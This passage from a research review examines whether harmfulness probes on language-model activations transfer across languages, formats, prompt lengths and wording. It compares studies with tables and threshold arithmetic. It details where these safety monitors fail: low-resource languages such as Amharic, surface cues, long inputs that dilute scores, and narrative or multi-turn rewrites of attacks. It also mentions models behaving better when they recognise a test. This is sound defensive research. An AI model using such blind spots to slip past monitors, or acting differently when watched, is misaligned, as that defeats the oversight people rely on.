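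If a probe works on a new variant once its threshold is changed, the model may still have variant-specific units, because partial merging can produce the same result. In the toy model after the merge, B scores higher than all harmless text and needs only a lower threshold, yet the model still has a unit that detects B separately. A successful new threshold also doesn't show that the representation is as good as in the original language, since a weak signal can support a useful threshold if the harmless test examples are easy.

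A probe can miss some variants because it has learned a surface cue. Suppose all the harmful examples in the training data are blunt commands and the harmless ones are polite questions. A probe could score perfectly on that data by detecting commands, then miss a harmful request phrased as a question. This can happen within one language, and even in a model with a single, fully shared harm direction.

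Even the length of a prompt can be a cue. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) compared harmful requests with ordinary instructions from an unrelated dataset. A classifier that used only token count reached an AUROC of 0.688, but only 0.534 on harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording. Balani and Panda also describe an experiment by Schwarz (2026) in which a difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of at least 0.996 when the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources, but between 0.590 and 0.690 on pairs matched for topic and form.

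A probe can appear to transfer between languages when the negatives are easy but fail to transfer when they are hard. Balani and Panda trained two probes on English activations from Qwen2.5-7B, one with easy negatives and one with hard negatives. On Amharic, the AUROC was 0.977 with easy negatives but 0.561 with hard ones. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.997 in English, so it could handle hard negatives in that language.

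The Amharic result rules out a simple threshold problem for the hard cases, because the ranking was close to random. Balani and Panda trained no probe on Amharic, so it is unclear whether the model has a separate direction for harm in Amharic or fails to recognise the harm at all. The machine translation may also have made some harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart. The probe with hard negatives read layer 23 of 28, so using a late layer did not guarantee transfer here. But Balani and Panda chose that layer for its performance in English, and another might have worked better in Amharic.

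**The model may never compute the concept for some variants.** In the toy model, harmful B texts would then have the activation (0, 0, 0), the same as harmless ones, so no choice of weights or threshold could separate them. The same would happen if a model understood too little of a language to recognise what a user was asking for.

The test is to train a new probe on the variant, but a failed probe is not conclusive because it may have had too few examples. When Aziz and colleagues built directions from a few examples in a low-resource language, the directions usually did worse than the one from widely used languages with an adjusted threshold. The new directions improved with more examples, so the early failures came partly from too little data.

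A probe may also miss a variant because it reads activations from the wrong layer or token position. Balani and Panda cite work by Doda (2026) in which evidence of harm appeared at earlier tokens and had faded by the last token of the prompt, where many probes are applied. Developers should try several layers and token positions before concluding that the model doesn't compute the concept. They should also use hard negatives, because a probe trained on the variant can succeed by learning a surface cue specific to that variant.

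The model's refusals are a poor substitute for this test. As Aziz and colleagues point out, a model that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it without refusing. A probe could catch the request only in the second case.

Several of these reasons can apply at once. Developers can estimate how much each contributes by testing the original probe at its original threshold, then at a new threshold, and finally comparing it with a probe trained on the variant. In the toy model after the merge, the original probe misses 50% of harmful B texts at a threshold of 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduces the misses to 16%, but also flags 16% of harmless texts. A probe trained on B, with its own midway threshold, reduces both rates to about 2%. The improvement from the new threshold shows how much the old threshold hurt detection, and the further improvement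 from retraining shows how much the direction did. Both comparisons need enough labelled examples for the differences to exceed chance variation.

### When a language moves every score

Harmful text can score lower in another language either because the gap between harmful and harmless text is smaller or because all scores are lower by the same amount. Suppose variant B is a language in which harm has the same direction and strength as in A, but every text scores 1.5 points lower. Harmful texts then score 0.5 and harmless ones −1.5. The gap is still 2, but a threshold of 1 misses every harmful text. If every text scored 1.5 points higher instead, harmless texts would score 1.5 and the probe would flag all of them. The AUROC within the language is 1 in both cases.

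The analysis by Yang and colleagues separates this shift from a change of direction. Applied to harm and language, it splits the average activation for each combination into four parts:

average activation = base + s·harm + c·language + s·c·interaction

Here s is 1 for harmful text and −1 for harmless text, while c is 1 for one language and −1 for the other. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average in the same language leaves 2·harm + 2c·interaction. The language part cancels out, so it has no effect on the alignment α. The interaction part makes the harm direction differ between languages. If the harm and interaction parts are at right angles,

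α = (‖harm‖² − ‖interaction‖²) / (‖harm‖² + ‖interaction‖²)

A model can therefore have perfectly aligned harm directions and still need a different threshold for each language.

*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) reports a similar breakdown for NLLB-200, a translation model, using single words without context. The concept accounted for 44.7% of the variation in the activations, and a constant shift for each language accounted for 25.7%. The remaining 29.6% was specific to each combination of concept and language. Subtracting each language's own average brought translations of the same word closer together than subtracting one average for all languages. These results show that language shifts can be large, but they don't measure the shifts for harm in a chat model.

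In the study by Oppong and colleagues, Swahili prompts in Llama show both effects. The difference between harmful and harmless Swahili prompts had a cosine of 0.46 with the English harm direction, by far the highest in the study. But the prompts' raw projections on that direction were negative, which on its own might suggest that the model treated them as harmless. Oppong and colleagues conclude that researchers should analyse raw projections and differences separately.

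Even after correcting for the shift, the Swahili gap along the English direction was 27% as large as the English gap. This is partly because the cosine between the two differences was 0.46, and partly because the Swahili difference was only about 59% as long as the English one (0.27 / 0.46). If harmless prompts had the same average score in both languages, the average harmful Swahili prompt would still fall well short of a threshold midway between the English harmless and harmful averages.

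Scores on harmless text show how much of a drop comes from a shift. In the invented table of English and Swahili scores in the first section, harmful Swahili requests scored 2.0 points lower on average than harmful English ones. Harmless Swahili requests scored 1.2 points lower, so 1.2 points of the drop came from a shift and the other 0.8 from a smaller gap between harmful and harmless scores. Developers can correct the shift using only harmless Swahili text, which is much easier to collect than harmful examples. Lowering the Swahili threshold by 1.2 points would raise false alarms to roughly the English rate if harmless scores vary equally in the two languages. Lowering it further to make up for the smaller gap would flag more harmless requests.

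## Do harmfulness probes trained in one language work in others?

Probes trained in one widely used language, such as English, usually work well in others. For low-resource languages such as Amharic and Swahili, three studies from 2026 disagree. In June, Aziz and colleagues found that a direction learned from widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts. In August, Oppong and colleagues found that very little of the English direction carried over. In September, Balani and Panda argued that probes no longer transfer well once the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones. All three used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Much of the disagreement seems to come from their choice of harmless prompts.

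### Good ranking where models rarely refuse

Aziz and colleagues grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers train on. Ten high-resource languages have more than 1% each, seven medium-resource languages have 0.1% to 1%, and six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) have less than 0.1%. They took harmful prompts from AdvBench and two similar English collections, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, then translated them with Google Translate. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, separate from those used to find the direction.

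They calculated one difference-of-means direction from all ten high-resource languages, using activations at the last token of each prompt. To choose a layer, they removed the direction from the model's activations at each layer in turn and measured how often the model still refused harmful prompts. With the direction removed at the best layer, Qwen2.5-7B refused almost no harmful prompts in high-resource languages, and Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B refused fewer than 15%. The direction therefore affects refusal as well as separating the two kinds of prompt.

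Projections on this direction gave an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. The models' own behaviour was much worse. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each model refused:

| Languages | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource (average of 10) | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% |
| Medium-resource (average of 7) | 74.4% | 92.5% | 69.8% |
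| Low-resource (average of 6) | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% |
| Swahili | 22.9% | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| Amharic | 4.4% | 72.7% | 9.8% |

On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which answers were refusals. It agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of 600 low-resource answers, and most of its mistakes were counting other answers as refusals, so the true rates are probably a little lower. The models refused about 10% of harmless prompts in low-resource languages. Yoruba was an outlier, where Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished between them.

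This is fairly good news for monitoring, because a probe can rank harmful prompts above harmless ones even in a language where the model answers most harmful requests. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average in all three models, so a threshold chosen in high-resource languages would miss many of them. Aziz and colleagues also had to add more of the direction to Qwen's activations to make it refuse prompts in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

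The harmless prompts are easy negatives, which weakens the AUROC figures as evidence. AdvBench and Alpaca prompts differ in topic, length and phrasing as well as in harmfulness. The same prompts were translated into every language, so many of these differences were present in all 23. A direction that partly reflected them would transfer too, even if the model did not represent harm in a way shared across languages.

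### The same comparison with harder harmless prompts

Balani and Panda tested this objection. They trained a logistic regression probe on Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B activations for English prompts, then applied it to nine other languages without further training. With easy negatives, the probe had to separate AdvBench prompts from Alpaca instructions. With hard negatives, it had to separate the harmful and harmless prompts in XSTest, which was designed to reveal when models refuse harmless requests because of their wording. The researchers translated the prompts with a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200.

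The AUROC results were:

| Language | Resource level | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
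| Hindi | medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

With easy negatives, the study reproduces the good transfer that Aziz and colleagues reported. With hard negatives, the score fell by only 0.007 for French on Qwen, but by about 0.2 for Swahili and about 0.4 for Amharic. The 95% confidence interval for Amharic on Qwen runs from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may have done no better than chance. The intervals for Swahili (0.725 to 0.843) and Telugu (0.666 to 0.899) are wide but stay below every result for a high-resource language.

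Even the smaller losses matter at the strict thresholds that monitors need. If scores in each class were normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts would catch about 94% of harmful ones at the English AUROC of 0.997. The corresponding rates would be 87% for French, 41% for Hindi and 11% for Swahili. This calculation sets a separate threshold for each language, and using the English threshold for all of them could do worse.

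The layers that worked best in English also fit the view that probes can do well on the easy test by using surface cues. In Aya, the best layer for easy negatives was layer 3 of 32, where the model has done very little processing, and the best for hard negatives was layer 20. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, the best were layer 13 for easy negatives and layer 23 for hard negatives.

### Which half of XSTest was harmful?

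Balani and Panda's description of XSTest is muddled. They call the 200 harmful prompts "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones" and the 250 harmless prompts the remaining safe ones. Taken literally, this means the test contains no harmful prompts.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has the opposite arrangement. It contains 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of unsafe requests, 25 for each of ten types, and 200 clearly unsafe prompts made by slightly editing the safe ones. For example, "Kill a Python process" became "kill a person".

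The mistake is probably only in the wording. The prompt counts match the unsafe and safe halves exactly, and a probe would be unlikely to reach an AUROC of 0.997 in English by separating two groups of safe prompts.

### Translation quality and tokenisation

Poor translation could produce the same pattern, since translation systems also tend to do worse in low-resource languages. Balani and Panda translated the hard prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short sequences of characters two texts share. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but their losses on Qwen were 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019. Translation quality as measured by chrF therefore can't explain why Telugu did so much worse than the other two.

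Across all nine languages, losses on Qwen tended to be larger where chrF was lower (correlation −0.75). Much of this correlation came from Amharic, which had the lowest chrF (55.5) and the largest loss. Without Amharic, the correlation was −0.46, which chance could easily produce with eight languages.

They also calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely resource level and loss are related after removing the part that chrF can predict. It was 0.695 on Qwen and 0.709 on Aya, with published p-values of 0.038 and 0.032. Both correlations can be reproduced from the table of results, but the p-values don't account for the extra variable. Correcting for this raises them to about 0.056 and 0.049, so the evidence is borderline at the usual 0.05 threshold. However, leaving out Amharic, the language with the worst translations, raises the partial correlation on Qwen to about 0.86,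 so the relationship doesn't depend on that language.

A simpler comparison leads to a similar conclusion. The three low-resource languages had the three largest losses on both models. If resource level were unrelated to the losses, there would be a 1 in 84 chance of this happening on a given model. The second model adds less evidence than a fully independent test would, because both models received the same translations.

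Another possible explanation is tokenisation. Models split words in some languages into many small tokens, which might make it harder to gather the meaning of a prompt at its last token. Balani and Panda counted tokens per word of the English original. For Qwen, the count ranged from 1.07 in Mandarin to 8.19 in Telugu. Languages with more tokens per word had larger losses, with correlations of 0.59 on Qwen and 0.72 on Aya. Once they accounted for both chrF and token count, the correlation with resource level dropped to 0.28 on Qwen and 0.42 on Aya, neither of which is distinguishable from chance.

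Token count alone does not explain the Hindi result well, though. Qwen used about as many tokens per English word for Hindi (5.34) as for Amharic (5.16), but the AUROC fell by only 0.069 in Hindi, compared with 0.416 in Amharic.

Nine languages are enough to show that strong transfer with easy negatives can hide weak transfer with hard ones, but too few to identify the cause. Low-resource languages tend to combine less training text, worse translations, more tokens per word and less safety training, and a sample of three languages per resource level is unlikely to include one with only some of these problems. Changing one factor within a single language would be more informative, for example by comparing machine translations into Swahili with translations by native speakers.

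### What else changed between the two tests

The easy and hard conditions differ in their harmless prompts, their layers, and their harmful prompts, which changed from AdvBench commands to XSTest questions. Some of the loss could therefore come from less blunt harmful prompts or from a layer that transfers badly.

The probes used the layers that worked best for English. This may have hurt transfer, because Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that English shares the fewest harm features with other languages in late layers. However, the two models lost similar amounts even though the hard-negative layer was about 80% of the way through Qwen and 60% of the way through Aya. Results for both kinds of negatives at every layer would show whether the choice of layer mattered.

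The test prompts were also translations of the probe's own training prompts. With 450 examples and 3,584 weights, a probe can learn to recognise individual prompts. If the French version of a prompt produces nearly the same activation as the English one, the probe can classify it correctly without having learned anything general about harm. The English figures don't have this problem because each English prompt was scored by a probe trained without it. The figures for French and Spanish may be too high, and new prompts might have made the Swahili result even worse.

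Both models also ran with their weights compressed to 4 bits. This evidently did little damage in English but could have done more in languages the models handle less well.

Using XSTest creates a more specific problem with translation, though this is our own analysis and not a finding of either paper. Some XSTest safe prompts are safe only because an English word or phrase has two meanings. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten types of safe prompt, including one that uses words with a second, harmless sense, as in "execute a plan", and another that uses figures of speech, as in "kill time".

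A translation system may translate such phrases literally. In Swahili, "kill time" could become "kuua wakati", where "kuua" means to kill a living thing. A reader might find the phrase odd or even threatening, and a probe that scored it as harmful would not be clearly wrong. Translating it back word for word would return "kill time", so the prompt would get a perfect chrF score. Two languages could therefore have the same average chrF even if one had many more of these errors.

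The two types make up 50 of the 250 safe prompts. If those 50 all scored like harmful prompts after translation, and the other 200 ranked as well as they do in French, the AUROC would be 0.8 × 0.993 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.89. That would account for about half of the gap between French and Swahili on Qwen. Other types could be mistranslated in similar ways, since a translator could think "Python process" refers to a snake. But such errors would have to affect most of the safe prompts to bring the AUROC down to the 0.561 found in Amharic.

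Native speakers could check this by reading the translated prompts, but many studies lack this check for some languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), for instance, the researchers reviewed machine translations into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik using their knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian.

Balani and Panda trained on English alone, whereas Aziz and colleagues averaged over ten languages, which should cancel some of what is specific to English. The collapse on hard negatives may therefore be smaller for a direction learned from many languages, but neither study tested this.

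### How much of the English direction carries over

Oppong and colleagues compared directions across languages instead of measuring how well a probe ranks prompts. They machine-translated Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a model should decline, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations. Let r_en be the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations in English, and r_t the same difference in another language.

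Their main measure, the retained component, is the length of the part of r_t that lies along the English direction, as a percentage of the length of r_en:

retained component = 100 × (r_t · r_en) / (r_en · r_en) = 100 × cos(r_t, r_en) × ‖r_t‖ / ‖r_en‖

The retained component is 100% if the other language's difference between harmful and harmless prompts has the same direction and length as the English one. It is 0% if the two differences are at right angles, and negative if harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. For Twi in Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two differences is 0.143 and the Twi difference is 60% as long as the English one, so the retained component is 8.6% (0.143 × 0.60).

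These are the results for corrected literal translations at layer 16:

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

All twelve combinations except Swahili in Llama retained less than 10%. Rewriting the prompts to suit local culture changed little. Swahili in Llama retained 27.7%, and the other eleven again retained less than 10%.

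A low cosine doesn't have to mean a low AUROC. The AUROC depends on the gap between harmful and harmless scores compared with how much scores vary within each class. If scores vary normally with a standard deviation σ in both classes,

AUROC = Φ(‖r_t‖ × cos(r_t, r_en) / (√2 × σ))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose r_t and r_en both have a length of 10 and their cosine is 0.1. The gap along the English direction is then 10 in English but only 1 in the other language. If σ is 0.4, the AUROC in the other language is still 0.96, because even a small gap is large compared with the variation. If σ is 1, it is 0.76.

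A threshold set on English prompts would be a much bigger problem. Suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average in both languages, while harmful prompts average 10 in English and 1 in the other language. A threshold midway between the English averages would be 5, so the probe would miss nearly all harmful prompts in the other language, even though it ranks most of them above harmless ones. A retained component of 10% is therefore compatible with the high AUROC and lower scores that Aziz and colleagues found.

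A negative component is harder to reconcile with their results. If harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones, the AUROC should usually be below 0.5. The component is negative in six of the twelve combinations, including Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5-7B. Aziz and colleagues found good separation in those two languages in the same model. They read layer 15 instead of 16, so depth is unlikely to explain the difference.

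The harmless prompts are a more likely cause. Oppong and colleagues took the English ones from a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, the Twi ones from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, and the Amharic, Hausa and Swahili ones from collections of instructions in those languages. Each difference therefore mixes harm with whatever else distinguishes Do-Not-Answer questions from that collection. Even if harm had the same direction in every language, these other factors would make the measured directions differ.

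The effects of prompt source would need to be large to bring the cosine between two languages down to 0.05. Suppose the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each language is the sum of a shared harm part and a source part specific to that language, all at right angles to each other. If the harm and source parts are equally long, the cosine is 0.5. For a cosine of 0.05, the source part must be more than four times as long as the harm part. This is possible, given how well a probe can separate prompts from different collections, but Oppong and colleagues did not measure it. Using translations of the same harmless prompts in all five languages would show how much the sources matter.

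Probes outside safety research have failed for a similar reason. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays, using nine collections in seven languages. The average score, where 1 is perfect agreement with the official levels and 0 is chance, fell from 0.587 to 0.379 on collections that were not in the training data. They conclude that the probes had learned features of each collection, such as its topics and tasks, instead of a general signal of proficiency.

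Aziz and colleagues kept the same differences between sources in every language, which can make transfer look better than it is, while Oppong and colleagues changed the sources from one language to another, which can make it look worse.

They also applied logistic probes trained in English to the harmful prompts in the other languages. In Mistral, the probes gave harmful Swahili prompts a fairly high average probability of being unsafe, even though the cosine there was −0.15. This could be because logistic regression finds a different direction from the difference of means, or because the language itself raised every score. The average for harmful prompts can't distinguish between these explanations without the scores for harmless prompts.

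### Probes trained in the low-resource language itself

A probe trained on the new language can show whether the model has usable information about harm in that language. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained such probes in 18 languages on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. They paired each of 385 AdvBench prompts with a harmless version of similar length and structure. For example, they paired a request for a letter inciting violence with a request for a letter encouraging peace. They then translated all the prompts with Google Translate.

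These harmless prompts are harder than Alpaca instructions but easier than those in XSTest. A probe can't use length or sentence structure to tell the two classes apart, but it can still rely on individual words such as "violence" and "peace".

Ifebi and colleagues divided the languages into four tiers by how much text was available for training. On prompts not used in training, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.85 from early layers onwards in the first three tiers, which include Hindi, Indonesian and Swahili. The probes did worse in the lowest tier, and those for Yoruba and Zulu were close to chance in late layers of all three models.

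They also measured the angle between the probe direction for English and the one for each of the other languages. It was 40° to 65° (cosine 0.77 to 0.42) for the highest tier and about 85° to 90° (cosine below 0.1) for the lowest. The angles stayed much the same from early to late layers, so these models showed no sign of bringing the harm directions of different languages closer together.

The information can therefore be present in a language, but along a different direction from the one a probe learns in English. The size of the angles is less certain. Each probe had around 4,000 weights and was trained on only 770 prompts, so two probes trained on different English prompts could also point in somewhat different directions. The angle between two such English probes would be a useful baseline. Noise is a particular problem in the lowest tier, where a probe with near-chance accuracy has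 no meaningful direction to compare.

The Yoruba results seem to conflict with those of Aziz and colleagues, whose direction separated Yoruba prompts well above chance. Both sets of Yoruba prompts came from Google Translate, but Aziz and colleagues used easier negatives and read from early or middle layers of each model. Information about harmfulness may be present in those layers and fade in later ones, or their direction may have relied on surface cues.

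### Cases of good transfer

In a five-week project, Wiryadi tested whether the high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues work in Indonesian. Wiryadi translated the evaluation datasets and applied the probes without retraining them. On Llama 3.1 8B, the mean AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896, averaged over ten training runs. On Gemma 3 12B, it fell from 0.897 to 0.887.

This loss is small compared with the 6% to 13% that the same probes lost when moved from synthetic training data to more natural text. The test is also harder than distinguishing AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts, because each evaluation dataset contains both high-stakes and low-stakes cases. A probe therefore gains little by recognising which dataset a text came from.

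The project covers only one language, Indonesian, which the models probably know fairly well and which uses the Latin alphabet, as English does. The mean AUROC can't show whether scores shifted, so a threshold chosen in English might still catch fewer cases in Indonesian.

*Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe trained in English transferred perfectly to Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The probe detected lies about capital cities, a narrow task with very uniform prompts, and all five languages are high-resource.

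Harmfulness probes may have more trouble with prompts that mix languages than with prompts translated entirely into another language. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that probes performed close to chance on mixed-language prompts, whether they were trained on English or on ten languages.

### Which reasons for a miss do the results support?

The previous section gave four reasons why a probe might miss a variant: a separate direction, a shared direction with lower scores, a surface cue, and a concept the model never computes. Different results support different reasons, and each result has at least one other plausible explanation.

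| Result | Reason it supports | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| High AUROC but lower harmful scores in low-resource languages (Aziz and colleagues) | Shared direction with lower scores | A surface cue that survives translation |
| Good transfer with easy negatives, poor with hard ones (Balani and Panda) | Surface cue in the easy test; separate direction or missing concept in the hard test | Literal translations, or a layer specific to English |
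| Less than 10% of the English direction retained (Oppong and colleagues) | Separate direction | Harmless prompts from different sources |
| Probes trained in Hindi or Swahili work, at a wide angle to English (Ifebi and colleagues) | Separate direction, at least in part | Noise in the fitted directions |
| Probes trained in Yoruba and Zulu fail in late layers (Ifebi and colleagues) | Missing concept | Information that fades after earlier layers, or bad translations |
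| AUROC falls by about 0.01 in Indonesian (Wiryadi) | None, since the ranking hardly changes | A shift in scores that AUROC can't detect |

Evidence from the four studies that include Swahili suggests that English and Swahili only partly share a harmfulness direction. Even with hard negatives, an English probe ranked harmful Swahili prompts above harmless ones much more often than chance, so its direction is related to harm in Swahili. But it did much worse than in French. A smaller gap between harmful and harmless scores could explain this difference, though a uniform shift in scores could not. Probes trained in Swahili did well on Ifebi and colleagues' matched pairs, which suggests that the model has more information about harm in Swahili than the English probe detects. A firmer conclusion would require testing both probes on the same hard negatives.

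None of these studies trained an Amharic probe on hard negatives, so it is unclear whether the model represents harmfulness in Amharic along a separate direction or does not represent it at all. Amharic training examples would help if the direction is separate, but if the concept is missing, no linear probe on these activations could detect the harm.

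## Do probes survive changes of format, length, wording and setting?

Even within English, probes often fail when the format, length, wording or setting of a text changes. Many of these failures seem to come from surface cues in the training data or from how a probe combines token scores. Separate directions are a more plausible explanation when truth or deception probes fail, but the evidence there is mixed.

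False alarms can help distinguish these causes. A probe whose direction represents only one variant will miss other variants, but there is no particular reason to expect it to flag harmless text. A probe that relies on a surface cue tends to miss harmful text that lacks the cue and to flag harmless text that contains it.

### Format

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Developers want to detect it because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reported that probes on Llama-3.3-70B generalised across different test and deployment prompts. But test prompts usually have lettered options or a fixed layout, so a probe could do well just by recognising the format.

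Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tried to separate purpose from format using four sets of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Format | Test prompts | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks | ShareGPT messages rewritten as multiple-choice or structured problems |
| Conversational | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, another benchmark | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats |

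Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the ShareGPT messages. Devbunova also matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the ordinary messages, because the questions were originally about twice as long.

A standard probe learns only from benchmark questions and ordinary messages, so format and purpose always change together in its training data. Devbunova compared it with a probe trained on all four sets. At layer 24, the two probes labelled these shares of prompts as tests:

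| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual dialogue openings | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary ShareGPT messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe missed every conversational test prompt and flagged nearly all the ordinary requests in benchmark format. The results were almost the same from layer 8 to layer 31. These errors suggest that the probe relies on a surface cue. The cue seems to be the layout, since rewriting the ordinary messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect. Small details of the layout also mattered. DeepSeek-V3 had initially filled in answers in some of the rewritten prompts, and the probe flagged only 55% to 70% of them. After Devbunova removed the answers, the probe flagged 94% to 95%.

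Training on all four sets largely fixed these errors, but it is less clear that the new probe detects testing in general. Its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognise MuTual dialogues and DeepSeek's style of rewriting. Prompts from a fifth source in a new format would be a better test. Neither probe labelled any prompts from AdvBench or HarmBench as tests, even though both datasets were built to test models. The model may have treated these prompts as real harmful requests, or the probes may have learned something narrower than evaluation awareness.

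We also can't tell from the repaired probe whether the model has one direction for testing or two, because training on both variants worked in the toy model even before the merge.

### Length

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, because training on very long ones takes a lot of compute. They then hid harmful requests in large amounts of computer code. They built harmless long prompts in a similar way, and these averaged over 900,000 tokens.

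A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. Averaging alone could explain the difference. If a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10, and the surrounding harmless code has 900,000 tokens that each score −1, the whole prompt averages −0.999, almost the same as the −1 the code would average alone.

An attention probe is supposed to avoid this by giving more weight to relevant tokens. If s_j is the score of token j and a_j its weight, the total is

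score = Σ a_j s_j / Σ a_j

The probe learns to compute the weights from the activations. But even a very large weight on the harmful tokens can be too small in a long prompt. If each harmful token has 1,000 times the weight of a code token, the harmful request in the example receives only 10% of the total weight. With 1,000 tokens of code, it would receive 99%. The attention probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 87.9% of long attacks.

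The researchers tried several designs that score a prompt by its most suspicious part instead. The MultiMax probe has several sets of weights, called heads, and each head outputs only the score of its highest-scoring token. The design they selected for further experiments takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and outputs the highest average. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs automatically, to search for new designs.

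| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Ten-token windows (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
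| AlphaEvolve design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Separate directions for short and long prompts probably did not cause the original failure. The two linear probes in the table learn their weights in the same way but combine token scores differently when scoring a new prompt. Changing how the scores are combined, with a threshold chosen to suit, reduced missed long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%, so the weights learned from short prompts must also respond to harmful requests in long ones.

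However, relying on the highest token score makes false alarms more likely. If each token in a harmless prompt independently had a one-in-a-million chance of an extreme score, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of containing at least one. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts. Averaging over ten-token windows reduces the risk of false alarms because a single unusual token has less influence.

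Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The selected design, trained without any long prompts, had an overall error of 2.6%, close to the 2.4% for the attention probe trained on long prompts. The overall error gives false alarms on ordinary traffic much more weight than missed attacks. Each result comes from the best of 100 training runs, chosen using separate validation data, although choosing the run helped much less than choosing the design.

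The new designs were less successful with other changes. The selected probe missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a narrative, about the same as the ordinary attention probe. A text monitor running on Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% of the multi-turn attacks and 20.7% of the rewritten ones. Passing the probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to this monitor gave a lower overall error than using either alone.

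The narrative attacks show that a probe design that handles long inputs can still fail when the wording changes. Kramár and colleagues report error rates at one threshold for each probe, so we can't tell whether the probes failed to rank the disguised requests above harmless ones or ranked them correctly but scored them below the threshold.

### Wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found much larger drops in performance when they tested probes on new collections of prompts. They trained probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to separate Alpaca instructions from one of two collections of harmful prompts, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but they detected 0% to 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those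 in AdvBench.

Probes on larger models did no better. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval detected 41.7% of AdvBench prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and 16.7% on the 70-billion-parameter version. This is some of the clearest evidence that probes on large models can also fail to transfer.

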